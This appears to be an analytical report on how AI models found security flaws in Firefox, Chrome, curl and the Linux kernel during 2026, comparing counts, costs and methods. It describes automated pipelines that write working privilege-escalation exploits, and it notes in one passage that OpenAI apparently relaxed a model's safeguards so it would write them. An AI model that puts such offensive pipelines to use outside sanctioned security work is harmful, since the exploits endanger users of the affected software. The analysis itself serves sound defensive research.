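Mozilla's chart ends in April, but later releases give some idea of what followed. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity, according to the French technology site Clubic. IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* reported that Firefox 161 fixed 110 on 24 November. Both releases came after the change in identifiers, so their counts should be close to the number of bugs. Dividing each count by the length of the period it covers removes the effect of the release schedule.

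| Period or release | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 258 | 5 |
| February 2026 | 61 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 76 | 17 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
| Firefox 159 (two weeks) | 167 | 84 |
| Firefox 161 (two weeks) | 110 | 55 |

On these figures, Mozilla was still fixing 11 to 17 times as many security bugs per week as in 2025, but fewer than in April. The last two rows are approximate because they leave out small updates between the main releases, such as the one described in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), which fixed two flaws. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and April was probably unusual because Mozilla was then fixing what Mythos Preview had found in its first search of the code.

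The number of fixes also depends on how many engineers are available to write them. 何 reports that Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, compared with about 10% a year earlier. If they are working at full capacity, the number of fixes per week will stay the same even when the models find more bugs. A fall in fixes could mean that the models are finding fewer bugs or that the remaining bugs take longer to repair.

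The share of serious flaws has hardly changed. High-severity flaws made up 64% of the 22 found by Anthropic, 66% of the 271 found by Mythos Preview and 65% of the 167 in Firefox 159. The Firefox 159 figure, from October, covers flaws from every source, not just one model, but it shows that Mozilla still had serious flaws to fix half a year after the April search. These percentages don't measure how hard the flaws were to find.

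Most of the October flaws came from old code. Mozilla still adds security fixes, but few new features, to some older versions of Firefox. Clubic reports that the version based on Firefox 153 received 145 fixes alongside Firefox 159, and the version based on Firefox 115 received 80. Mozilla (2026) released Firefox 153 on 21 July, and Firefox 115 dates from 2023. Fixes for older versions normally repair flaws that the newest version also has. If these fixes did the same, at most about 22 of the 167 flaws came from code added after July, and almost half had been in Firefox for about three years or more.

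New code is therefore not the main reason for October's count. The April search missed dozens of these flaws, unless Mozilla had already known about them for months. Mythos Preview may have missed the flaws in files it examined, or the harness may never have given it those files. The releases do not show whether the October finds came from a better model, another attempt with an old one or a wider search.

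### What Mozilla's engineers say about later models

In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that automated techniques could now cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Holley may have meant that the models can recognise every kind of bug, even if they miss many individual ones. The autumn releases are evidence against any stronger claim.

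Braun and Kerschbaumer, both at Mozilla, wrote in November that many recent releases had included more security fixes and that the company was still using the newest language models to find bugs. They did not say how much each model contributed.

Grinstead made a stronger claim the same month, saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery metrics. The public counts are not enough to confirm or refute this. Firefox 161 came out two weeks after the first reports on Mythos 5.2 and had fewer fixes than Firefox 159, but fixes lag behind discoveries. His statement is the best evidence that newer Anthropic models still improve vulnerability discovery in Firefox. It would be much stronger evidence if Mozilla published how many confirmed flaws each model found in the same code.

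### OpenAI's finds in Firefox

OpenAI has also searched Firefox. Mozilla (2026) credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting several flaws in Firefox 154, released on 18 August. Of the first twenty entries in October's list for Firefox 158, Mozilla's own staff reported nine, Burnett six, and other researchers five. Mozilla rated all six flaws Burnett reported high in severity, and most were in the JavaScript engine, which Anthropic had searched first in its work with Opus 4.6.

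In early November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes and Mozilla had begun distributing security updates. Mozilla has therefore acted on at least some of the reports, but the figure of 81 comes from OpenAI, which was promoting the model at the time.

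Some of the 81 flaws may also be among the 167 fixes in Firefox 159, so adding the two numbers could count them twice. Firefox 159 came out about a week before OpenAI's announcement and could already have included fixes for many of the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found. Others may have been fixed in earlier or later releases. 何 says that the model had been finding these flaws since April, although OpenAI launched it only in November. If the April date is right, the fixes could be spread over half a year of releases, and an earlier model may have found some of the flaws.

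Mozilla's credits are not enough to determine the overlap because they name the person or organisation that reported each flaw, not the model that found it. Burnett's August finds appeared before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. Mozilla's staff had access to OpenAI's models and may have used them to find flaws credited to Mozilla. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes the discovery of all 167 flaws fixed in the release to OpenAI's tools, which is hard to believe given how many reporters shared the credit for Firefox 158.

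If OpenAI's count is correct, 81 new flaws is a lot for a program that Anthropic and Mozilla had been scanning for most of the year. GPT-6 Cyber found fewer flaws than Mythos Preview, which found 271, but it searched late, like model C in the earlier example, so the lower count isn't evidence that it is worse. Nor is finding 81 flaws that earlier scans missed evidence that it is better, because OpenAI may have searched parts of Firefox that those scans had neglected, or made more attempts.

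### Chrome

Google's security engineers began using language models on Chrome in 2023 to extend their fuzzers. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), they worked on an agent called Naptime in 2024 and on its successor, Big Sleep, in 2025. Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and in the browser's graphics code. In early 2026 the engineers built a harness around Google's Gemini models to search the rest of the browser. Its early finds included a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

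Google has since improved the harness, which can now use several models, including openly released ones from other organisations, and draw on Chrome's past vulnerabilities and the full history of its code. A second agent criticises the findings, using security notes from Chrome's developers. The harness can also run over the same code several times, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Because Google was changing the models, the harness and the number of attempts together, we cannot tell from its totals how much a better model contributed.

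Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, both released in June. It had fixed 1,036 in the previous 23 versions, released over about two years, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports. The average rose from 45 fixes per version to 536. Google confirmed in July that AI was responsible for the increase.

Later updates had fewer fixes each:

| Chrome update | Date in 2026 | Security fixes |
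|---|---|---|
| 149 and 150 together | June | 1,072 |
| Late July update | July | 370 |
| 156 | 20 October | 353 |
| 157 | 3 November | 213 |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 |
| Further update to 158 | 1 December | 229 |

The figure for version 156 comes from Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), and the figure for version 157 comes from ASCII.jp's *Google Chromeに213件の脆弱性 最新版に更新を*. Arntz's *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (2026) gives the number for version 158, and PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) gives the number for December. According to an article on longform.social, 429 was the number in the release notes for Chrome 149 alone, though news reports sometimes give it as Chrome's record for June.

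Google's weekly rate of fixes seems to have changed little since June. The number of fixes per update in the table fell by more than half, but Google had also started to release new versions twice as often. If Chrome 149 and 150 each covered about four weeks, Google was then fixing about 134 bugs a week. The last four updates in the table cover roughly eight weeks and contain 999 fixes, or about 125 a week. The later figure may be an underestimate, because Google had also begun to test smaller security updates between the main ones.

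Chrome's fixes had levelled off by the autumn, but at about ten times the earlier rate. The models may still have been improving. Better models may have found harder flaws as the easier ones ran out, or Google may have been fixing bugs as fast as its staff and tools could manage. Counts for individual models would help to separate these explanations, but Google's release notes credit AI for only some fixes.

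Those credits show that other companies' models are finding serious flaws too. Google rated six flaws in Chrome 156 critical. It credited four to Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, and noted that Claude helped with one of them. OpenAI's AI tool Codex Security found the fifth, and Google staff reported the sixth. Chrome 158 also had six critical flaws, two of which researchers found with the help of AI. The December update had 21, including ten from Ge, though Google has not said that Claude found all ten. PCQuest reports that by Chrome 156, Google had fixed 62 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's AI-assisted research.

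The increase from six critical flaws to 21 may reflect a new model, or a single researcher turning to a new part of the browser. Five of the 21 were in one graphics component. Chrome's ratings also can't be compared with Firefox's, because Mozilla uses "critical" much more narrowly.

In mid-2026, Google's security engineers were preparing for vulnerability reports to keep arriving in large numbers. The Chromium Projects' *Chrome Security 2026 Q2 Update* (2026) describes automatic tools that reproduce incoming reports, rate their severity and send them to the right developer. Big Sleep now searches V8 without human help, because the engineers have given it a reliable way to check whether a crash matters. Google also changed its payments to outside researchers to reflect how many flaws its own AI tools were finding. That could discourage some researchers and reduce outside reports, even if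 just as many flaws remain.

### Safari

Apple's figures show no comparable surge, but they cover all its products, not just Safari. According to Сизов (2026), in *Завдяки штучному інтелекту*, an independent count had reached 482 fixes for 2026 by the beginning of August, which was close to the number for 2015 and on course to match or exceed the 2025 total. Apple may have used AI less, or found less with it. But the count can include only what Apple discloses, and a company could fix hundreds more flaws it found itself without changing the total if it issued no identifiers for them. A similar count of Firefox's CVEs before October would have missed most of what Mozilla's harness found.

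## Why did curl's maintainer report that new models found almost nothing?

Curl transfers data to and from servers, and many other programs use its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it. In spring 2026, while Mozilla was fixing hundreds of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, the same model found one minor vulnerability in curl. In August, Stenberg wrote that the AI tools he relied on were reporting nothing more. Seven weeks later, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with one release, more than with any earlier release.

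### One flaw in 178,000 lines

Stenberg never used Mythos Preview himself. Anthropic had offered the model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, and he signed a contract for access, but weeks passed without him getting it. Someone who had access then offered to scan curl and send him a report. He received the report on 6 May and published his account, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, on 11 May 2026.

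The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code. The model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's security team studied them for several hours and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with hardly any false positives.

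AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already examined curl over the previous eight to ten months. Their findings had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The roughly twenty bugs from the new scan looked small next to that total, but were not obviously a worse result for one scan than the earlier tools' combined rate of about 20 to 40 fixes a month.

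Stenberg saw no evidence that the Mythos set-up found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He also wrote that the first tools had "many more and easier bugs to find" and that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. This depletion weakens his case against the model, because even a much better one could have found few bugs in code that earlier tools had already searched.

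A fair comparison would have required scanning curl as it was before the earlier tools examined it. A reader asked Stenberg about this, and he replied that he would leave such comparisons to someone else because he mostly cared about improving curl.

In the same post, the maintainer still wrote that AI tools find flaws far better than traditional code analysers, that all modern models are good at it, and that more bugs would be found in curl.

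### What the May scan missed

On 24 June, curl published 18 vulnerabilities, then a record, with version 8.21.0. According to the project's public list, curl's *CVEs*, at least a dozen were already in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the scan. Nine more followed on 2 September, all of which had been in the code since at least May 2025.

The code that Mythos Preview scanned therefore contained at least 21 vulnerabilities that curl's team later confirmed, apart from any the team fixed in the week before the scan, and the model found one of them.

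The method may be part of the reason. According to a note in the report, several agents read files in parallel, and a main session rechecked each suspected flaw against the source code. The note doesn't mention running curl to reproduce one, the step that Mozilla's engineers considered decisive. It also states that finding anything in curl's most heavily used parts was unlikely, and the scan found nothing there. Stenberg accepted the scan as a gift and never asked what it cost, so we don't know how many attempts the model had.

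Other people using different tools found most of June's vulnerabilities. By late May, halfway to the release, the team had confirmed eleven. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* quotes Stenberg as saying that AI tools had found them, that none of the new ones came from Mythos, and that there were plenty of good models.

AISLE (2026) found six of the 18, including one that was 25 years old. The company says Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a wave of research. If so, June's record partly reflects the extra effort of researchers looking for what Mythos had missed.

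### August 2026

The reports exhausted curl's maintainers, and they stopped accepting them during July. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened on 3 August, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 8 August 2026 that only seven had arrived that week, one of them a real vulnerability. In his email of 14 August, he said the rate of reports was low and mentioned no new confirmed vulnerabilities. Anyone following curl then could reasonably have thought that its flaws were running out.

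*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes what happened next. Stanislav Fort is AISLE's chief scientist, but his account reproduces Stenberg's own public posts.

- **24 August:** Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. Mythos said it could find no more, and OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Zeropath had nothing either. AISLE ran its system on curl and began sending reports the same day, including three that became CVEs.
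- **25 August:** Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0" and "Aisle: 29". His team had not yet finished reviewing the 29 reports.
- **26 and 27 August:** AISLE reported three more flaws that became CVEs.
- **28 August:** The number of pending CVEs had risen from three to ten. Six of the ten came from AISLE, all rated low.
- **2 September:** Curl released version 8.22.0 with fixes for all ten.

AISLE sells the system, so it had a commercial reason to publicise this result, but curl's team decided which reports were vulnerabilities. The advisory for one of the six, curl's *CVE 2026 80229* (2026), also credits Fort and dates his report to 24 August. Stenberg had announced the empty lists before AISLE sent its findings, so AISLE could not have picked a weak result for comparison afterwards. AISLE could still choose whether to publish its own result, and companies are unlikely to write about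 finding nothing.

One tool finding no flaws doesn't mean that none remain. The newest of the six flaws AISLE found had been in curl for about 15 months, so recent changes to the code cannot explain why Mythos and Codex Security missed them. AISLE had also missed them at first, although its engineers had been scanning curl for most of a year.

The result is much weaker evidence about which model is best. Fort doesn't say which models AISLE used, how often they ran or what they cost. In his post, Stenberg doesn't say which version of Mythos found nothing or how thoroughly it searched. People also contributed to AISLE's results. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the company's accurate findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

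It is also unclear how many of the 29 reports described vulnerabilities. On a page for customers, AISLE says that curl's team rejected only one report and considered 22 valid minor bugs, leaving six. It attributes another 18 CVEs, published in October, to a later audit that Stenberg requested. But in a press release, AISLE (2026) says that 28 of the 29 were valid, "with six CVEs addressed" in September and another 18 in October, which suggests that 24 of the 28 were vulnerabilities.

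Stenberg's own writing doesn't settle the matter. He wrote in an email on 5 September 2026 that the team had stopped assessing reports a few days before the release and was returning to a long queue, most of it from AISLE. Some of those reports were already known to be real vulnerabilities, so AISLE's August work probably produced more than six CVEs, but we can date only six with confidence.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing in Linux and had "no idea what Aisle is doing differently". He has no evident stake in AISLE's success, so his remark is more useful than the company's own claims. But he gave no numbers and did not say which other tools had searched the same code.

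### The autumn releases

Curl's count of vulnerabilities kept rising after the empty lists. In an email on 9 October 2026, Stenberg called the 24 vulnerabilities awaiting release a record, in a cycle two weeks shorter than usual. AISLE had found 18 of them. In another email on 16 October, two days after the release, he reported five more confirmed flaws and concluded that the wave was not over. By 24 October, about ten new reports were arriving each day and the team had thirteen confirmed flaws waiting. The number waiting reached 18 in mid-November and 19 by 5 December, four days before the next release.

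| Release date in 2026 | Weeks since previous release | CVEs | CVEs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 September | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 9 December (planned) | 8 | 19 pending | 2.4 |

The low figure in September and the high one in October mostly reflect when the maintainers handled reports. They accepted none in July, then left much of AISLE's August batch until after the September release. Together the two releases had 34 CVEs in 16 weeks, or 2.1 a week. The maintainers have therefore been confirming vulnerabilities at a fairly steady rate of slightly more than two a week since May. Before that, curl had published 188 in about 28 years, an average of one every eight weeks.

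If more people are searching, the number of vulnerabilities found can hold steady even as each scan finds fewer. Stenberg says a great many people and AI systems probe curl every day, but he doesn't know how many. He has also noticed that researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities. Publishing a flaw can therefore make related ones easier to find, even though fixing it leaves one fewer in the code.

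Nearly all these flaws were minor. The one important exception was a use-after-free error that Anthropic reported in September and curl rated high severity. Under rare conditions, an attacker could have used it to run commands on someone else's machine. The team brought the October release forward by two weeks because of it. According to Stenberg, curl had published only two other flaws with that rating since 2021, the latest in 2023.

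The report reached curl on 15 September, about three weeks after Mythos had returned nothing. The team rushed out a release because the flaw was already in users' copies of curl, so it was almost certainly in the code Mythos had searched in August. Anthropic found it with a new service called OSS Scanner, which regularly checks important open-source projects. It is unknown whether the scanner succeeded because of a newer model, a better harness or more attempts.

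### Anthropic's second list

That discovery persuaded Stenberg to enrol curl in OSS Scanner, as he explained in an email of 14 November 2026. The first results arrived on 5 November, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the team judged them. This scan and the one in May are worth comparing because both came from the same company and covered curl.

| | May, Mythos Preview | November, OSS Scanner |
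|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities claimed | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed by curl's team | 1 | 5 |
| Judged ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Judged not to be bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Other bugs listed | about 20 | 23 |

The November scan found five times as many vulnerabilities as the first, although curl had published about 50 others in between. The team had also become stricter, and now classes some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs instead of low-severity vulnerabilities. The November figure might have been higher under the old standard.

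This is evidence that Anthropic's scanning had improved, but the improvement may not have come from a better model. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't disclose which model OSS Scanner uses. The harness and the budget may also have changed, and some of the five flaws could be in code added after May.

All five flaws were low in severity, and Stenberg thought the findings were so trivial that he might withdraw curl from the programme if they continued in the same way. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever encountered them. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, and the team still had eleven bugs to fix when he wrote. The team received another 25 findings in early December, all of which Anthropic rated low, and postponed them until after the release.

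The scanner was therefore good at finding bugs but poor at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Curl's team classed 80% of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports the team had received earlier in the year. The stricter standard accounts for some of the difference. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says AI tools still struggle with this distinction, though he adds that human reporters do too. Reports of invented flaws have nearly disappeared since spring. He wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all made with some help from AI.

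The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is still the best measure available for curl, but it depends on what curl's team counts as a vulnerability. If the team keeps raising its standard, the number could fall without any change in the models or the code.

### Other libraries

Other maintainers have described a similar change, mostly without numbers. In April, Stenberg wrote that worthless AI reports had been replaced by a growing number of good ones. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reported that the maintainers of glibc (the standard C library on most Linux systems), Vim (a text editor) and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside browsers) agreed with him.

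Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy load balancer, saw different people report the same flaw within days. He argued that keeping such a flaw secret until a fix was ready had become pointless, because someone else with the same tools could publish it the next day. Flaws that several people find at about the same time must be easy for current tools to find, so a burst of reports like the one in April can fade while harder flaws remain.

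Mythos Preview's report on curl listed no memory errors. Years of fuzzing alone cannot explain this, because the model found one in FFmpeg, which is equally well fuzzed. According to the report, curl avoids these errors partly because shared routines limit how much memory it uses and how large a number it accepts. These routines block whole types of error throughout the code, much as Mozilla's design change blocked one route out of Firefox's sandbox.

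AISLE found far more vulnerabilities in curl than in the average project it listed. At one point it listed 261 CVEs in 67 projects, and by October it had passed 500 in more than 100. That is an average of four or five per project, compared with 35 in curl. The comparison is rough, because AISLE had worked on curl for about a year and may have spent far less time on most of the others.

The flaws differed more clearly in severity. AISLE counted 115 of the 261, or 44%, as high or critical, while the curl project rated none of AISLE's 35 curl flaws as high. Different rating scales explain part of this gap, but the remaining flaws in curl still seem less dangerous than those in most of the software AISLE has examined.

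### Size, age and earlier audits

Size explains much of the contrast between curl and the browsers. The May scan found one vulnerability in 178,000 lines of curl, while Firefox has tens of millions of lines. At the same rate, a scan of a 20-million-line program would find about 110 vulnerabilities. The 271 that Mythos Preview found in Firefox would then be a little more than twice the number expected from size alone. One finding is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but comparing 271 directly with one is misleading because it ignores the difference in size.

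Age explains little of the difference, since both programs have roots in the 1990s and the scans found old flaws in both. According to Stenberg, curl's developers have also rewritten each current line of their code about four times on average.

Earlier searches probably help explain why Mythos Preview found so little in curl. Fuzzers and paid auditors had tested curl for years, and three AI tools had scanned it for most of a year before Mythos Preview did. Mozilla, by contrast, had begun its own agentic scans only a few months earlier, so the easiest flaws were more likely to be gone from curl. But many others remained, since curl has confirmed about 70 vulnerabilities since the May scan.

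Those other vulnerabilities were often less suited to automatic scanning. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and only 14 came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Many of the rest were logic errors, which a memory-error detector cannot confirm, such as reusing a connection with the wrong login details or skipping a check on a server's identity.

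The first results also took very different amounts of effort. Mozilla's engineers searched Firefox with a harness they had built and tuned for it, while Stenberg received a single report from a scan someone else had designed.

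## What happened when the Linux kernel was scanned again with a newer model?

OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel in July 2026 and again in October with a newer model. Both scans looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 in July. The newer model, which OpenAI launched in November as GPT-6 Cyber, found 948 in October.

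This is the closest public case to a repeated measurement, because one company searched the same program twice, counted the same kind of flaw and reported what each scan cost. But OpenAI had a product to promote. It published the October result on 4 November and launched the model the next day.

The flaws are serious, but an attacker can't use them to break into a machine from the internet. Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux et développe des stratégies d'exploitation* explains that the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, for example through a hijacked account.

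### The October run by stage

OpenAI ran the October scan on the latest kernel at the time. Agents first chose 5,034 targets, totalling about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the cost of the two most expensive stages, which implies that the other stages cost about $121,000 combined.

| Stage | Result | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the 5,034 targets | 2,308 suspected flaws | $316,500 |
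| Reproducing them in virtual machines | 1,724 reproduced flaws | part of the $121,000 |
| Writing exploits | 1,169 exploits that give full control | $775,900 |
| Writing patches and merging duplicates | 948 distinct flaws | part of the $121,000 |

The search took 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw and succeeded with three quarters of them within 30 hours. In 2025, Heelan estimated that o3 produced about one useful report for every 50 that were noise, though o3 had no tools.

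Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* describes the remaining 584 as false positives, but some may be real. OpenAI says most failed because they required special permissions, precise timing or unusual conditions. It classed only 3.1% as errors of analysis, in which the model had assumed something impossible. That is about 70 even if the percentage refers to all 2,308 candidates.

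Of the reproduced flaws, 1,238 seemed to allow privilege escalation and 313 seemed to leak information. The agents wrote working exploits for about 94% of the first group and 93% of the second, and tested them on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. This is a stricter test than Mozilla's engineers normally apply.

### What counts as one flaw

Several exploits can depend on the same mistake in the code. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI's agents wrote a candidate patch for each exploit, and that OpenAI used these patches to group the exploits. The grouping reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws, about a fifth fewer.

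The total therefore depends on how broad the patches are. If five exploits rely on one faulty routine, they count as one flaw when a single patch fixes the routine, but as five when each gets its own narrow patch. Some of OpenAI's first patches were too narrow and missed variants of the flaw they were meant to fix. Stricter instructions and several rounds of revision improved them, but if some narrow patches remained, the count of 948 is a little too high. Kernel developers may also divide the flaws differently when they write their own fixes.

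Another possible error is an exploit that uses a flaw other than the one assigned. In OpenAI's early run, 20 of the 200 exploits that agents claimed had this problem. Those 20 gave full control, but they did not show that the assigned flaws were dangerous. OpenAI then added an independent check, because otherwise one easily exploited flaw could have made many others look exploitable.

If the July scan took place before OpenAI added this check, a similar share of its 166 flaws may be false positives. About 149 would then be genuine, and the increase by October would be larger than reported.

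OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. By early November they had sent 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Clubic noted that OpenAI had not said how many of its patches the maintainers had accepted. All 948 flaws count as confirmed because a test reproduced them, but OpenAI designed and ran that test.

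### Flaws per dollar

The July scan cost $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

| | July | October | October ÷ July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 |
| Flaws per $100,000 | 32 | 78 | 2.4 |

The average cost of a flaw fell from about $3,095 to $1,280.

The larger budget does not explain the whole increase. If the July model had kept finding flaws at the same rate, it would have found about 392 in a scan of October's size. October's total was 2.4 times that. The July model would probably have found fewer than 392, because more attempts with one model bring diminishing returns, so 2.4 may understate the improvement.

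However, dollars are an imperfect measure of effort, because OpenAI calculated both costs in API credits, at prices it sets. If it charged less for the same amount of computing in October, the newer scan would look more efficient even if the two models were equally capable. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also calls its costs an upper limit, because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper.

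A more serious problem is that both totals count only flaws that the model both found and exploited. Exploit writing took 64% of October's budget, and searching took only 26%. News reports on the July scan give its final count but not how many flaws Sol reproduced. If Sol had reproduced 1,000 flaws and could exploit only a sixth of them, most of the later gain would have come from better exploit writing. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them.

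GPT-6 Cyber is better at writing exploits than its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If the same improvement of about half applied to the kernel, it would account for only part of the 5.7-fold increase, and the rest would have to come from finding more flaws or from the larger budget. But OpenAI used Sol in July, not GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Sol may have been considerably worse at writing exploits, so better exploit writing could account for more of the increase.

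Sol's safeguards might also have reduced its total. OpenAI's researchers had presumably relaxed them, since Sol could hardly have written 166 kernel exploits under its normal restrictions, but even occasional refusals would have lowered the count.

### What stayed the same between the scans

ETV Bharat reports that both models used "the same testing system", which suggests that OpenAI kept the harness fixed. But IT之家 describes the July scan only as similar, and OpenAI had experimented with removing some of the technical guidance it gave its models. The harness may therefore have differed in some details, even if the design was the same.

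The kernel had changed by October, when OpenAI scanned the latest version after about three months of fixes. The budget had also more than doubled. News coverage omits which targets OpenAI searched in July and how long that scan ran. Agents choose the targets, so a newer model could have picked different files even with the same instructions. Choosing better files is an advantage, but a different one from noticing more flaws in the same file.

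An earlier result, from June, cannot be treated as a third scan in this comparison. The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 privilege-escalation exploits for the kernel among the results of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme, and Punto Informatico attributes them to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The 24 were the programme's results up to that point, with no stated budget or coverage, so the sequence of 24, 166 and 948 is not evidence of rapid, regular growth.

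A better control would have been to run Sol again in October on the same kernel and targets, with the same budget as GPT-6 Cyber, which would have cost OpenAI another $1.2 million. Without that run, the two scans are good evidence that OpenAI's whole system improved, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from the model.

### Flaws that others had already found

Many other people were searching the kernel at the same time. OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis in ten days. By then, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43. A further 299, almost a third of the total, were under public discussion, as Fadilpašić (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

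If these groups don't overlap, people outside OpenAI already knew about 403 of the flaws, or 43%. OpenAI counts 588 as previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Subtracting the 61 and the 299 from 948 gives 588, so OpenAI apparently treated the 43 flaws with patches in preparation as new. Without them, the number would be 545.

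The October scan therefore found between 545 and 588 new privilege-escalation flaws. The full 948 is still the better measure of what the model can find, because a flaw does not become easier to notice when someone else has also found it. This assumes that the agents couldn't read the public discussion while they worked.

The October scan found 588 new flaws, 3.5 times as many as all 166 from July, or 1.5 times as many per dollar. This comparison probably understates the increase, because other people had probably found some of July's flaws too. The increase therefore does not come entirely from counting flaws that others already knew about.

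The overlap also suggests that other people's tools could have found many of the flaws. While Linux 7.1 was being prepared, Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in reports to the kernel's security mailing list, because different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools (Kundu, *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*). The number of reports can therefore rise much faster than the number of distinct flaws.

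### Was the kernel running out of flaws?

In July, Sol found only 166 flaws of this kind in the kernel. A scan three months later found 948, even though developers had been fixing the kernel throughout. If Sol had found so few because earlier searches had already removed nearly all of them, the later scan should also have found few, whatever the model.

Some of the 948 October findings may have been July findings that nobody had fixed yet. Even if all 166 from July were among them, the October scan found 782 others, nearly five times July's total.

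New code is unlikely to explain so many flaws. Linux takes in most of its new code during a two-week period at the start of each release cycle, and only one of these periods, in the second half of August, seems to have fallen between the scans. To explain the difference, that batch would have had to add more than 700 flaws that give an ordinary user full control. Most of the flaws were almost certainly already in the kernel in July.

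OpenAI may have searched less code in July and found all the flaws in it. For example, July's smaller budget might have covered only about 42% of October's targets. If Sol had found every flaw there, and flaws had occurred at the same rate in the rest of the code, the rest would have held about 226. The October scan found four times as many. The unsearched code would have needed far more flaws per line than the code OpenAI chose to search first, which would be odd if its agents had started with the most promising files.

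The density of the findings also makes it hard to believe that the code had run out of serious flaws. On average, the October scan found one exploitable flaw in every 3,000 lines it searched, while the May scan of curl found a single minor vulnerability in 178,000 lines. The two densities are not directly comparable, because agents selected the kernel code for looking risky.

OpenAI's test on a harder target gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company ran its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that Google pays researchers to exploit and that exposes less code to attackers. The system found only 21 privilege-escalation exploits in 112 hours, but the scan cost $32,936, less than 3% as much as the main one. That is about $1,570 per exploit, 23% more than in the main scan. If exploitable flaws had nearly run out in the hardened kernel, each exploit should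 have cost far more. Google's programme had accepted 26 previously unknown privilege-escalation exploits from researchers in 2026, and it had not confirmed OpenAI's 21 when OpenAI published them.

The October result is evidence against the idea that the supply of flaws in the whole kernel was limiting discovery. Even so, Sol might have found fewer than 166 flaws if it had searched the October kernel, because developers had by then fixed many of the flaws it could find.

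### Torvalds on fixes and reports

On 8 November, four days after OpenAI published its result, Torvalds wrote in his notes on a test version of Linux 7.4 that fixes for one part of the kernel were arriving faster than new reports. ITPro quoted this next to OpenAI's figures without mentioning that it was about only that part.

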